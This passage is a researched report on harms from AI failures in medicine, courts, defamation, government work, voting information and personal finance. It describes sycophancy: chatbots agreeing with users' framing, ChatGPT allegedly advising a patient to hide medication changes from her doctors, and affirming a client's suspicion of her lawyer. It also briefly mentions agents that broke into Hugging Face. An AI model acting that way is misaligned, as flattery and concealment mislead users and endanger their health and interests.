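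In this test, ChatGPT Health received the facts directly rather than through a confused patient, so it was responsible for the bad advice. Its bad advice did not always come from a lack of knowledge. DHInsights (2026) describes a patient with signs of early respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health identified the danger in its explanation but then advised the patient to wait.

Other products can avoid this fault. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that when a tool made for doctors was wrong, it tended to be overcautious. That is better for someone with an emergency, although a tool that sent everybody to hospital would also miss no emergencies.

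### When the patient already has a theory

Suppose a man with chest pain tells a chatbot he is sure it's only indigestion. If the chatbot agrees but would have told him to call an ambulance had he described the pain neutrally, that is sycophancy, a form of misalignment. If it would have missed the danger however he described the pain, it made an error. If it never asked whether the pain had spread to his arm, the fault is in its developer's design.

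Ramaswamy and colleagues tested something close to this by varying whether the scenario played down the symptoms. Playing them down multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7. If one answer in 11 would otherwise have been less urgent, this would raise the share to more than half.

This is the best evidence of misalignment in these health studies, because the patient's illness stayed the same and only the pressure on the model changed. It isn't conclusive, because a relative's remark that someone seems fine is also evidence, and a doctor would give it some weight. The model may have given it too much weight by mistake, without any tendency to please.

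Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy, died in February, and her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication without medical supervision and advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). They also allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for coming off the drug and was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

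Wan's parents say she went from taking 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none, and they claim this contributed to her death. No court has tested that claim, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Stopping an epilepsy drug can cause seizures, but people with epilepsy also die while taking their medication.

The full conversations could show whether ChatGPT wrongly judged the schedule to be safe or went along with a plan it would have advised anyone else against. If ChatGPT advised her to hide the change from her doctors, that would be hard to explain as a mistake about the drug.

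### Why AI can still beat doctors in a simulation

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had outperformed doctors in a study published in *Science*. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

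Both the system and the doctors worked in a simulation, without seeing a patient. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulation worked in an earlier version of the study. Each case starts with a few sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the doctor or AI orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case.

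In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely conditions, one picks tests, one watches costs and one checks the panel's work. The fifth argues against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it, a sensible protection against accepting the first plausible explanation. But much of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying models, and it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*.

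The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally pass such cases to specialists or a team. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) had criticised the earlier version for denying doctors textbooks and other help. They were partly right, since references raised the doctors' score by 14 percentage points in the new study, but the gap remained large.

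This result is compatible with the failure of Bean and colleagues' chatbot users, because the AI had a different task in each study. MAI-DxO chose the questions, got accurate answers in clinical language, and made the final diagnosis itself. Bean and colleagues' models mostly depended on what an untrained person thought to mention, and that person then had to choose between the models' suggestions. An AI system can therefore be better than a family doctor at diagnosis and still be of little use to a patient who reports only half their symptoms.

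The studies also used different comparison groups, doctors in one and ordinary people with a search engine in the other, and MAI-DxO used much newer models. The newer models may explain some of the difference in results, but nobody can tell how much until researchers repeat the experiment on the public with current models.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on an April study in *Science* in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital had already treated those patients, so the model's answers did not affect their care.

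Microsoft plans a follow-up study at the same hospital in which patients in the emergency waiting room will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors, according to EconoTimes and The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The study should show whether the system can get the facts from someone who is frightened, in pain or vague, but not necessarily whether patients understand its advice or get better.

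### Mistakes in the medical record

AI can affect patients who never use it. Many doctors now have software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. If a woman says she stopped taking her blood thinner in March but the draft lists it as a current medicine, she may never read the note, and the next doctor may plan an operation around a drug she no longer takes.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. The AI had invented something in 1.47% of the sentences, and clinicians judged 44% of those inventions serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. It left out relevant information at a higher rate, 3.45%.

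Small error rates per sentence add up over a whole note. If 1.47% of sentences contained invented information and these errors were spread evenly, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would have at least one. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same notes.

These are mostly errors, since nothing suggests that the software was pursuing another aim. They can be partly fixed. The 1.47% figure covers 18 set-ups, and by improving the instructions, Asgari and colleagues reduced serious errors to below the rates that earlier research had found in notes written by people. Some of these researchers worked for Tortus, which sells this kind of software. Bean and colleagues also cite independent research in which experts rated AI-written clinical documents as equal to or better than doctors' own.

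Omissions in AI-drafted consultation notes are harder to catch than made-up details. A doctor reading a draft may notice a medicine that the patient never mentioned, but has to remember the consultation to notice that an allergy is missing. The more carefully doctors check the drafts, the less time the software saves them.

### What doctors forget

AI can also affect patients when their doctor isn't using it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

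Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000. The doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

The doctors had probably got used to the software pointing things out and searched less carefully without it. But this was an observational study of 1,443 examinations, and the centres did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The study also can't show whether the effect lasts.

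The software was a specialised image detector, not a frontier model, and no one has shown that doctors lose diagnostic skill in the same way after using a chatbot. If they do, it could happen even when the chatbot works exactly as its maker intended, so the harm would not be a case of misalignment or error. It would affect patients when doctors had to work without the tool, such as during an outage or at a hospital that had not bought it.

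Hospitals could reduce the risk by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking what they find. However, patients examined without a helpful tool may get worse care that day.

### Utah's staged prescriptions

Utah is trying a more cautious way to let AI treat patients. On 5 October 2026, a pilot approved by the state began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes how a doctor's supervision loosens as the system treats more people:

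| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. This limit probably protects patients more than the stages do, because 100 patients are too few to rule out uncommon mistakes. Even if all 100 cases went well, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 3%, and after 500 faultless cases it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for an acne cream but would be far too high for an epilepsy drug.

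A reviewing doctor also may not know what the patient left out. Some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy, but a prescription for one can look sensible if the patient never mentioned that she was pregnant, so the system has to ask. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but in those cases a doctor has examined the patient and chosen the drug.

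### Compared with no care

Many people who consult a chatbot have no doctor available. A shortage of clinicians has left patients stuck on waiting lists, as Carvalho and colleagues accept, though they are sceptical of the claims for MAI-DxO. Сизов reports that Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit and has a product to promote, called the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply the biggest problem in health care.

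Bean and colleagues' control group is a fair comparison for someone at home late at night with a phone, and for that person the 2024 chatbots were no better than the usual alternatives. The experiment is less informative about people who would do nothing without a chatbot.

In emergencies, the chatbot's benefit depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose 100 people have emergencies like those in the ChatGPT Health test, and all of them follow its advice. About 48 go to hospital. If 30 would have gone without the chatbot, 18 more people get urgent care, but if 70 would have gone, 22 fewer do. Even in the first case, about 16 of the 30 who would have gone stay at home instead, assuming the chatbot is as likely to miss their emergencies as the others.

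Chatbots can also harm people by being too cautious. If they send most people with minor problems to a doctor, everyone waits longer for care, including patients who have never used a chatbot. Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that chatbot users rated their conditions as more urgent, but they recommended watching for this effect as use grows.

Imperfect AI is easiest to justify when a patient would otherwise get no care, and much harder to justify when the patient already has a doctor and a treatment that works. Wan had both, according to her parents, so her alternative to following ChatGPT's schedule was to keep taking her medication.

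## How do AI failures harm people's legal cases, reputations and dealings with government?

By 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had found 2,334 court cases in which someone relied on material that an AI system had made up, usually a ruling that does not exist. Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) that Charlotin does not think that is many, "all things considered". Fake rulings mostly hurt people who are already in court. Other AI failures have damaged the reputations and privacy of people who never used the system, and have put false information into police intelligence and answers given to voters.

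### How a model invents a ruling

A language model writes a citation as it writes any other text, adding one short piece at a time according to what its training has made likely. Citations have a regular form, with two names, a volume number, a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. That form appears so often in the training data that the model reproduces it almost perfectly. But the numbers for one obscure ruling may have appeared only a few times, and if the model has not retained them, it can still produce numbers that look right.

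The insurer Nippon Life (2026) says in a complaint against OpenAI that a woman suing it had cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, supposedly a 2013 ruling on an arbitration clause, at page 602 of volume 944 of a series of federal law reports. Nippon found that page 602 was in the middle of a case about unpaid overtime. When Nippon asked about *Carr*, ChatGPT summarised the supposed ruling and gave the same volume, page and year.

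The Illinois Supreme Court did decide a case called *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, so Nippon goes slightly too far in alleging that the case exists only in the woman's papers and ChatGPT's "mind". The real case concerned an arbitration clause and appears in volume 944 of a different series of case reports. ChatGPT seems to have combined a real name, subject and volume number with incorrect details, which can fool someone who remembers the real case.

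Training can also reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model trained on such scores learns to guess rather than admit ignorance. Court records rarely show whether the model could have told that its citation was doubtful, so it is usually unclear from them whether a fake ruling was a plain error or misalignment.

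### From filing to fine in *Mata v. Avianca*

In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, and Avianca asked a federal judge in New York to dismiss the claim. Mata's lawyers had only a limited subscription to a legal research service, so one of them used ChatGPT to look for rulings that supported his claim.

Mata's lawyers filed their reply on 1 March 2023. It cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations, according to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find the decisions. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated, which contained more false citations. One of Mata's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it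 was.

On 22 June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they had stood by the cases after Avianca and the court questioned them.

Castel dismissed Mata's claim on the same day because Mata had sued too late, so the fake rulings were probably not why he lost. ChatGPT made the original error, but the lawyers had several chances to correct it and could have done so by spending a few minutes in a law library.

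### Who files fake citations, and who pays for them

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* reports that most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026). A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed or suspected UK cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). The Guardian found a similar pattern in Britain, where this year's cases came mostly from people without legal training, often in employment tribunals.

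Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, used Charlotin's data to count the American cases:

| Year | US cases | Fines | Referrals for professional discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | 37 | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 | 59 |
| 2026, to late July | 668 | 58 | 21 |

More recently, the growth appears to have stopped. Charlotin's worldwide count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better models and tools.

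The counts for the latest quarters will rise as Charlotin adds more cases to his database. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal AI, recorded 2,184 cases in it on 10 October. Charlotin had added another 150 by 23 November, but the database held only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions dated from earlier quarters. The decline may still be real, but it is probably smaller than it appears.

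Mistakes may also be getting harder to spot. In February a US federal appeals court observed that they now often take the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). Anyone with a search engine can find out that a case does not exist, but checking whether a real case supports an argument requires reading it, which a person without a lawyer may not know how to do.

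The effect on clients is harder to establish than the effect on their lawyers. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a borrower tried to overturn the foreclosure of his mortgage. His lawyer cited six nonexistent cases in the opening brief, then added more in later papers while trying to explain them away, for a total of 23 fake citations. The court ruled against the borrower on every point. But he had defaulted on the loan and had already lost in the lower court, so a brief without fake citations might have failed too.

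People who represent themselves in court bear the consequences directly. In a 2023 case in Maine, a man without a lawyer cited two invented rulings in a suit against the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The court dismissed his complaint and ordered him to pay legal fees and costs. In Western Australia the same year, another self-represented man relied on fictitious cases in an appeal. The court dismissed the appeal but imposed no penalty.

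Fake citations generated by AI also harm people other than the litigants who file them. Opponents have to pay lawyers to search for rulings that were never made, and judges have less time for everyone else. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes a case in which five fake citations forced a New York magistrate judge to research lawyers' misconduct instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". A judge in Laredo, Texas, complained that one of the country's busiest courts had few resources to spare for finding such errors.

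These cases are still a small fraction of the filings that people write with AI. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves. AI detectors make mistakes, and Charlotin can count only the fake citations that a court noticed. But if the studies are even roughly right, most filings written with AI do not end in a ruling about invented material.

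### When a chatbot replaces the lawyer

A chatbot can give bad legal advice without inventing anything, which is the main allegation in the suit Nippon Life filed in March 2026.

In 2021, the insurer Nippon stopped paying Graciela Dela Torre disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and she sued. She settled in January 2024 and gave up any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. Nippon alleges that she then uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that it answered yes. She fired him and allegedly used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, 30 more filings to support it, and a second lawsuit with more than 50 filings.

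In February 2025, the judge in the original case refused to reopen it. He found the settlement valid and held that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit", so her lawyer had been right. Nobody has yet established how much ChatGPT contributed to her actions. By Nippon's own account, she told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement before she asked ChatGPT about it, so the chatbot did not give her the idea. It may, however, have helped persuade her to dismiss her lawyer, who was trying to talk her out of it.

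If Nippon's account is accurate, this looks like sycophancy. Dela Torre's question suggested its own answer, and ChatGPT had no evidence of the lawyer's motives beyond what she gave it. The evidence for sycophancy would be stronger if the same version of ChatGPT, asked neutrally, answered that a signed release and a final dismissal had ended the case. The federal rule that the motion relied on does let judges reopen cases because of fraud or new evidence, but Dela Torre didn't have a good enough reason.

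Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages from OpenAI, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that Nippon's frustration at having to defend itself against someone without a lawyer was no reason to hold OpenAI liable, RTÉ reported. The case was still pending in October.

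OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent needed to encourage someone to break a contract. Kalish thinks this is inconsistent with the company's promotion of ChatGPT as a useful legal tool. Nippon has responded by quoting OpenAI, which described the agents that broke into Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on their goal. That comparison is weak evidence about Dela Torre's conversations, because those agents were pursuing a goal over several days, while ChatGPT was answering a customer's questions.

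### Does free legal advice help people who can't afford a lawyer?

OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT "advances access to justice". Even its critics accept that people need legal help. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, which blames OpenAI for the Nippon case, argues that people want such tools because the legal system fails the people it is supposed to protect. Hicks, whose organisation builds free tools for checking citations, writes that people often represent themselves because they can't get a lawyer.

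Evidence that chatbots improve litigants' results is mostly anecdotal. NBC News reported in 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in California, lost her eviction case and then won on appeal with help from ChatGPT and another AI tool. Stories like hers reach journalists because the person won, and Charlotin's database includes cases because something went wrong, so neither can show how often a chatbot helps.

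Researchers could test whether chatbots help people who represent themselves in court by giving some of them access to one and comparing their results with other people's. Bean and colleagues did something similar with members of the public who worked through written medical scenarios. People using the chatbots often missed conditions that the models could identify by themselves, which is a reason for caution. But many tenants and debtors would otherwise get no advice at all, so that is the right comparison for them. A chatbot that correctly explains a court form or a deadline could save someone's home, even if it should not choose which rulings to cite.

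### False statements about people who never asked

A chatbot can also harm someone by giving another person false information about them. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. It replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and he sued OpenAI for defamation.

A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. ChatGPT displayed warnings that it could be wrong, and the journalist quickly realised the accusation was false and never published it. She concluded that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken it as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

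Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges much more damage. It sued Google in 2025 because an AI summary above the search results included a false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading it. If so, the reasoning in Walters' case is not very reassuring, because a journalist has a professional reason to check an accusation, whereas a homeowner choosing between two installers can just pick the other one.

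Both false statements look like plain errors. Nothing suggests that either answer was shaped to please the person asking or skewed towards the falsehood for any other reason. Such statements are hard for the victims to discover because a chatbot gives the accusation to one person at a time, rather than to a whole readership as a newspaper does. The victim may never find out why a customer or an employer lost interest.

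### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group based its estimate on a sample of 20,000 images. It did not look at users' requests, so it could not tell how many of the images showed real people who had not consented.

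The users were misusing Grok, but xAI's safeguards should have stopped them, and the company was slow to strengthen those safeguards. X first restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse them but did not stop those who paid. X did not announce until mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Since the company made this change within weeks of the outcry, it could probably have made it earlier.

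Warnings about accuracy don't protect the people in these pictures, because a fake nude can humiliate a woman even if everyone who sees it knows it's fake. Walters, by contrast, lost his case partly because the only person who saw the accusation knew it was false. A woman also can't prevent a fake nude by avoiding Grok, because the user needs only a photograph of her.

### Mistakes in police and government work

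AI mistakes can do more harm when an official passes them on, because people tend to assume that somebody has checked them. In November, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor for England and Wales had cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A year earlier, Stanford CIS (2025) reviewed 114 US cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database, which then contained no American prosecutors.

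West Midlands Police made a similar mistake before a football match in Birmingham in November 2025. The force advised banning supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and its intelligence mentioned trouble at an earlier match against West Ham, which was never played. The chief constable first told members of parliament that the force did not use AI for this work. In January 2026 he admitted that the fictitious match came from Microsoft Copilot, and he left his job days later. Inspectors found other errors and exaggerations in the intelligence that had nothing to do with Copilot, so the fans might have been banned anyway.

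False material has also reached the people who make welfare policy. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report on the automated system that penalises jobseekers, which had cost about A$440,000. The report cited academic work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. The government said the recommendations had not changed, and no jobseeker is known to have lost money because of the errors.

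The invented quotation was supposed to come from a case about Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that did far more harm with much simpler technology. Robodebt spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$500 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing, and could demand the benefits back. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way.

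In the Netherlands, tax officials used a risk-scoring system that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor, and they wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Neither scheme involved a frontier model. In both, officials treated a computer's output as proof and left people to show they were innocent. A better model would not solve that problem, and its fluent explanations might make a wrong decision harder to challenge.

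### Wrong answers about how to vote

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested whether chatbots could explain how to cast a vote. The largest test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and three Google products. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

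The accuracy of the answers depended more on the product than on the question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit behind the test, replied that it had found similar results on Claude's website. Microsoft said that it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

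An earlier test also found large differences between models. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models in June 15 questions about voting in each of ten states. In English, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark did so between 61% and 66% of the time. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

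These figures look worse than the October ones partly because an answer could fail for leaving out something important, such as the need to bring identification. Only 12% of the English answers were wrong or out of date. The researchers also picked states whose voting rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and asked each question only once. In a third test, by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

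Most of the mistakes seem to be plain errors rather than sycophancy. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on false claims, such as rumours of tampering with voting machines, and no model agreed with the claims more than 4% of the time. The models were better at rejecting false rumours about elections than at explaining how to vote, perhaps because journalists and officials have debunked the rumours many times, while a county may post a changed deadline on only one web page.

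AI models can give wrong answers even when they search the web. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95% of test questions about the midterms, yet the same model gave complete and accurate answers only 64% of the time in June, with web search on. A search can return last year's rules, or the model can find the right page and leave out an exception.

Spanish speakers got worse help in both tests. In June, 55% of answers in Spanish were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. In October, chatbots failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A refusal is safer than a wrong date if the voter then asks an election office, but some voters may give up.

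Neither test followed real voters, so nobody knows whether anyone lost a vote because of a chatbot. The errors are among the easiest to fix because the correct answers are public. In October, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to voting information that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026).

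## How can AI failures cost ordinary people money?

Bad advice is the best-documented way AI failures cost people money. Chatbots often misstate or leave out tax rules, savings rates and insurance conditions. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about half of adults in the United States and the UK report using chatbots for financial guidance. AI agents can also buy the wrong thing or pay too much, but the evidence for that comes mainly from a simulation.

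Nobody has a good estimate of how much money people lose to AI failures in total. PBS News' *Take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 19% of 2,000 US adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com, the company behind the survey, runs a platform for professional services and may benefit if people distrust chatbots. The 19% could also include people who followed sensible advice to buy a fund just before the market fell, and it may leave out people who overpaid tax on a chatbot's advice and never found out.

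### How often chatbots get money questions wrong

The largest recent test comes from Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers. It put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, on subjects such as debt, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, gives the results, which leave out one retired model:

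| | Answers wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% |
| Easiest questions | 46% |
| Hard questions | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 5, paid) | 39% |

Saturn marked strictly, failing any answer that left out a single required figure, rule, warning or deadline, and more than half of the failures were for incomplete answers. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures. If each failed answer had only one fault, about 3 or 4 in every 100 answers contained a made-up rule. That is much less alarming than the overall failure rate of 57%, but still a lot for a product with so many users. An omission can be just as expensive, since someone who gets a correct explanation of a tax relief but isn't told the deadline may miss it and lose the relief.

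The gap between free and paid models matters because people who can't afford an adviser are probably the least likely to pay for a chatbot. But people who pay for an adviser are still at risk. Randall also relays a warning from Macabacus, which makes software for finance teams, that most finance firms have sent a client an AI-generated error. The warning does not show how many clients lost money.

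The British consumer group Which? tested five free AI tools on 15 common questions. Its experts gave them average marks for accuracy of between 58% (ChatGPT and Perplexity) and 67% (Gemini). These are marks, not shares of correct answers, so they can't be compared directly with Saturn's figures. The individual mistakes are more informative:

- ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist.
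- Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted rates of capital gains tax that had been out of date since October 2024.
- ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to an advice service that had closed.
- ChatGPT and Gemini stated that travel insurers look back 60 to 180 days for existing medical conditions. British insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years.

The insurance mistake could be the most expensive. Suppose a woman had treatment for a heart problem a year ago and now buys travel insurance for a holiday in Florida. If she believes the chatbot, she won't declare the treatment, and she may not learn that her policy is worthless until a hospital bills her. Which? deliberately didn't mention that the question came from Britain, and the chatbots gave an American answer. Most people asking about their own holiday wouldn't think to mention their country.

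Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI got different results when it ran its own test with web search on. In an interview with Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Josh Wilson, who ran the investigation, accepted that it was only a snapshot. He argued that the scope for harm would still be enormous if even one user in 20 got such answers. His argument is fair, but the test can't show whether the true figure is one in 20 or one in 200.

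Most of these mistakes look like plain errors, but one from an earlier test may have been sycophancy. Which? asked how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance". ISAs are British accounts that shelter savings from tax, and the allowance was £20,000. Neither ChatGPT nor Copilot pointed out the mistake, and their advice could have led someone to break the rules. They may have been going along with the user, which would be sycophancy, or they may not have checked the figure.

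### Why models get tax returns wrong

Tax returns are a useful test because each one has a correct answer. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at the tax software company Column Tax, gave four models the complete information for 51 fairly simple American returns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every important line right in only 32% of its attempts.

Many of the mistakes were tiny. One example involved a single parent with a taxable income of $26,000. Claude Opus 4 applied the tax rates directly:

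10% of $16,550 + 12% of $9,450 = $2,789

People with incomes under $100,000 must use an official table, which lists the same tax, $2,792, for everyone between $26,000 and $26,050. The model's answer was off by $3. Allowing errors of up to $5 on each line raises Gemini's score to 52%.

Other mistakes could cost a family much more. The models consistently failed on parts of the Child Tax Credit and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which have complicated eligibility rules and can be worth thousands of dollars. One mistake can also make later lines wrong. In one return, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong poverty threshold to calculate a health insurance subsidy, which made the final tax bill wrong too. This is why Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81% of lines right but only a third of returns.

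Newer models have not improved much at calculating taxes unaided. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, ran a version of the same test for the 2025 tax year. GPT-6 got 38% of returns completely right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 40%. With web search, their scores rose to 66% and 64%.

GPT-6 did far better when it turned the official forms and instructions into a computer program and then ran the program on each return. The first version of the program got 95% of returns right, and after GPT-6 corrected it against a separate set of sample returns, it got 100%. Judging from the percentages, the researchers seem to have scored the programs on slightly fewer returns than the unaided models, but that could not explain such a large gap.

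The low scores therefore came from a poor method, not misalignment. Nothing was pushing GPT-6 towards a wrong answer, and it succeeded once it stopped trying to do hundreds of linked calculations directly. A taxpayer who pastes her payslips into a chatbot may not know which method it used. She may also forget to mention a second job, whereas the researchers gave the models every fact they needed.

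Governments have begun to offer their own chatbots. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* reports that the British government's was about 90% accurate in official testing, but less reliable on a smaller set of tax questions from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group. In one case, the chatbot opened with a general statement and gave the conditions only later. A hurried taxpayer could miss them and would still be responsible for getting the return right.

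### Does the advice leave people better off?

A chatbot can miss a deadline and still give better general advice than many people would otherwise have followed. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write the spending and investing questions they would ask a chatbot. They sent versions of those questions to GPT-5.2 and simulated the outcomes for people who followed its advice every year of their adult lives.

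The advice was mostly sensible. Nearly everyone in the simulation would have had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30 and invested mainly in diversified funds rather than individual shares or cryptocurrency. Many of the real people in the survey had saved very little. The researchers had considered whether a chatbot would simply tell people what they wanted to hear, and the results are somewhat reassuring.

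GPT-5.2 also made systematic mistakes. It told people to cut their spending sharply after losing a job even when they had enough savings to avoid it, and to spend too little in retirement. A pensioner who follows such advice goes without things she could have afforded, though she doesn't lose money.

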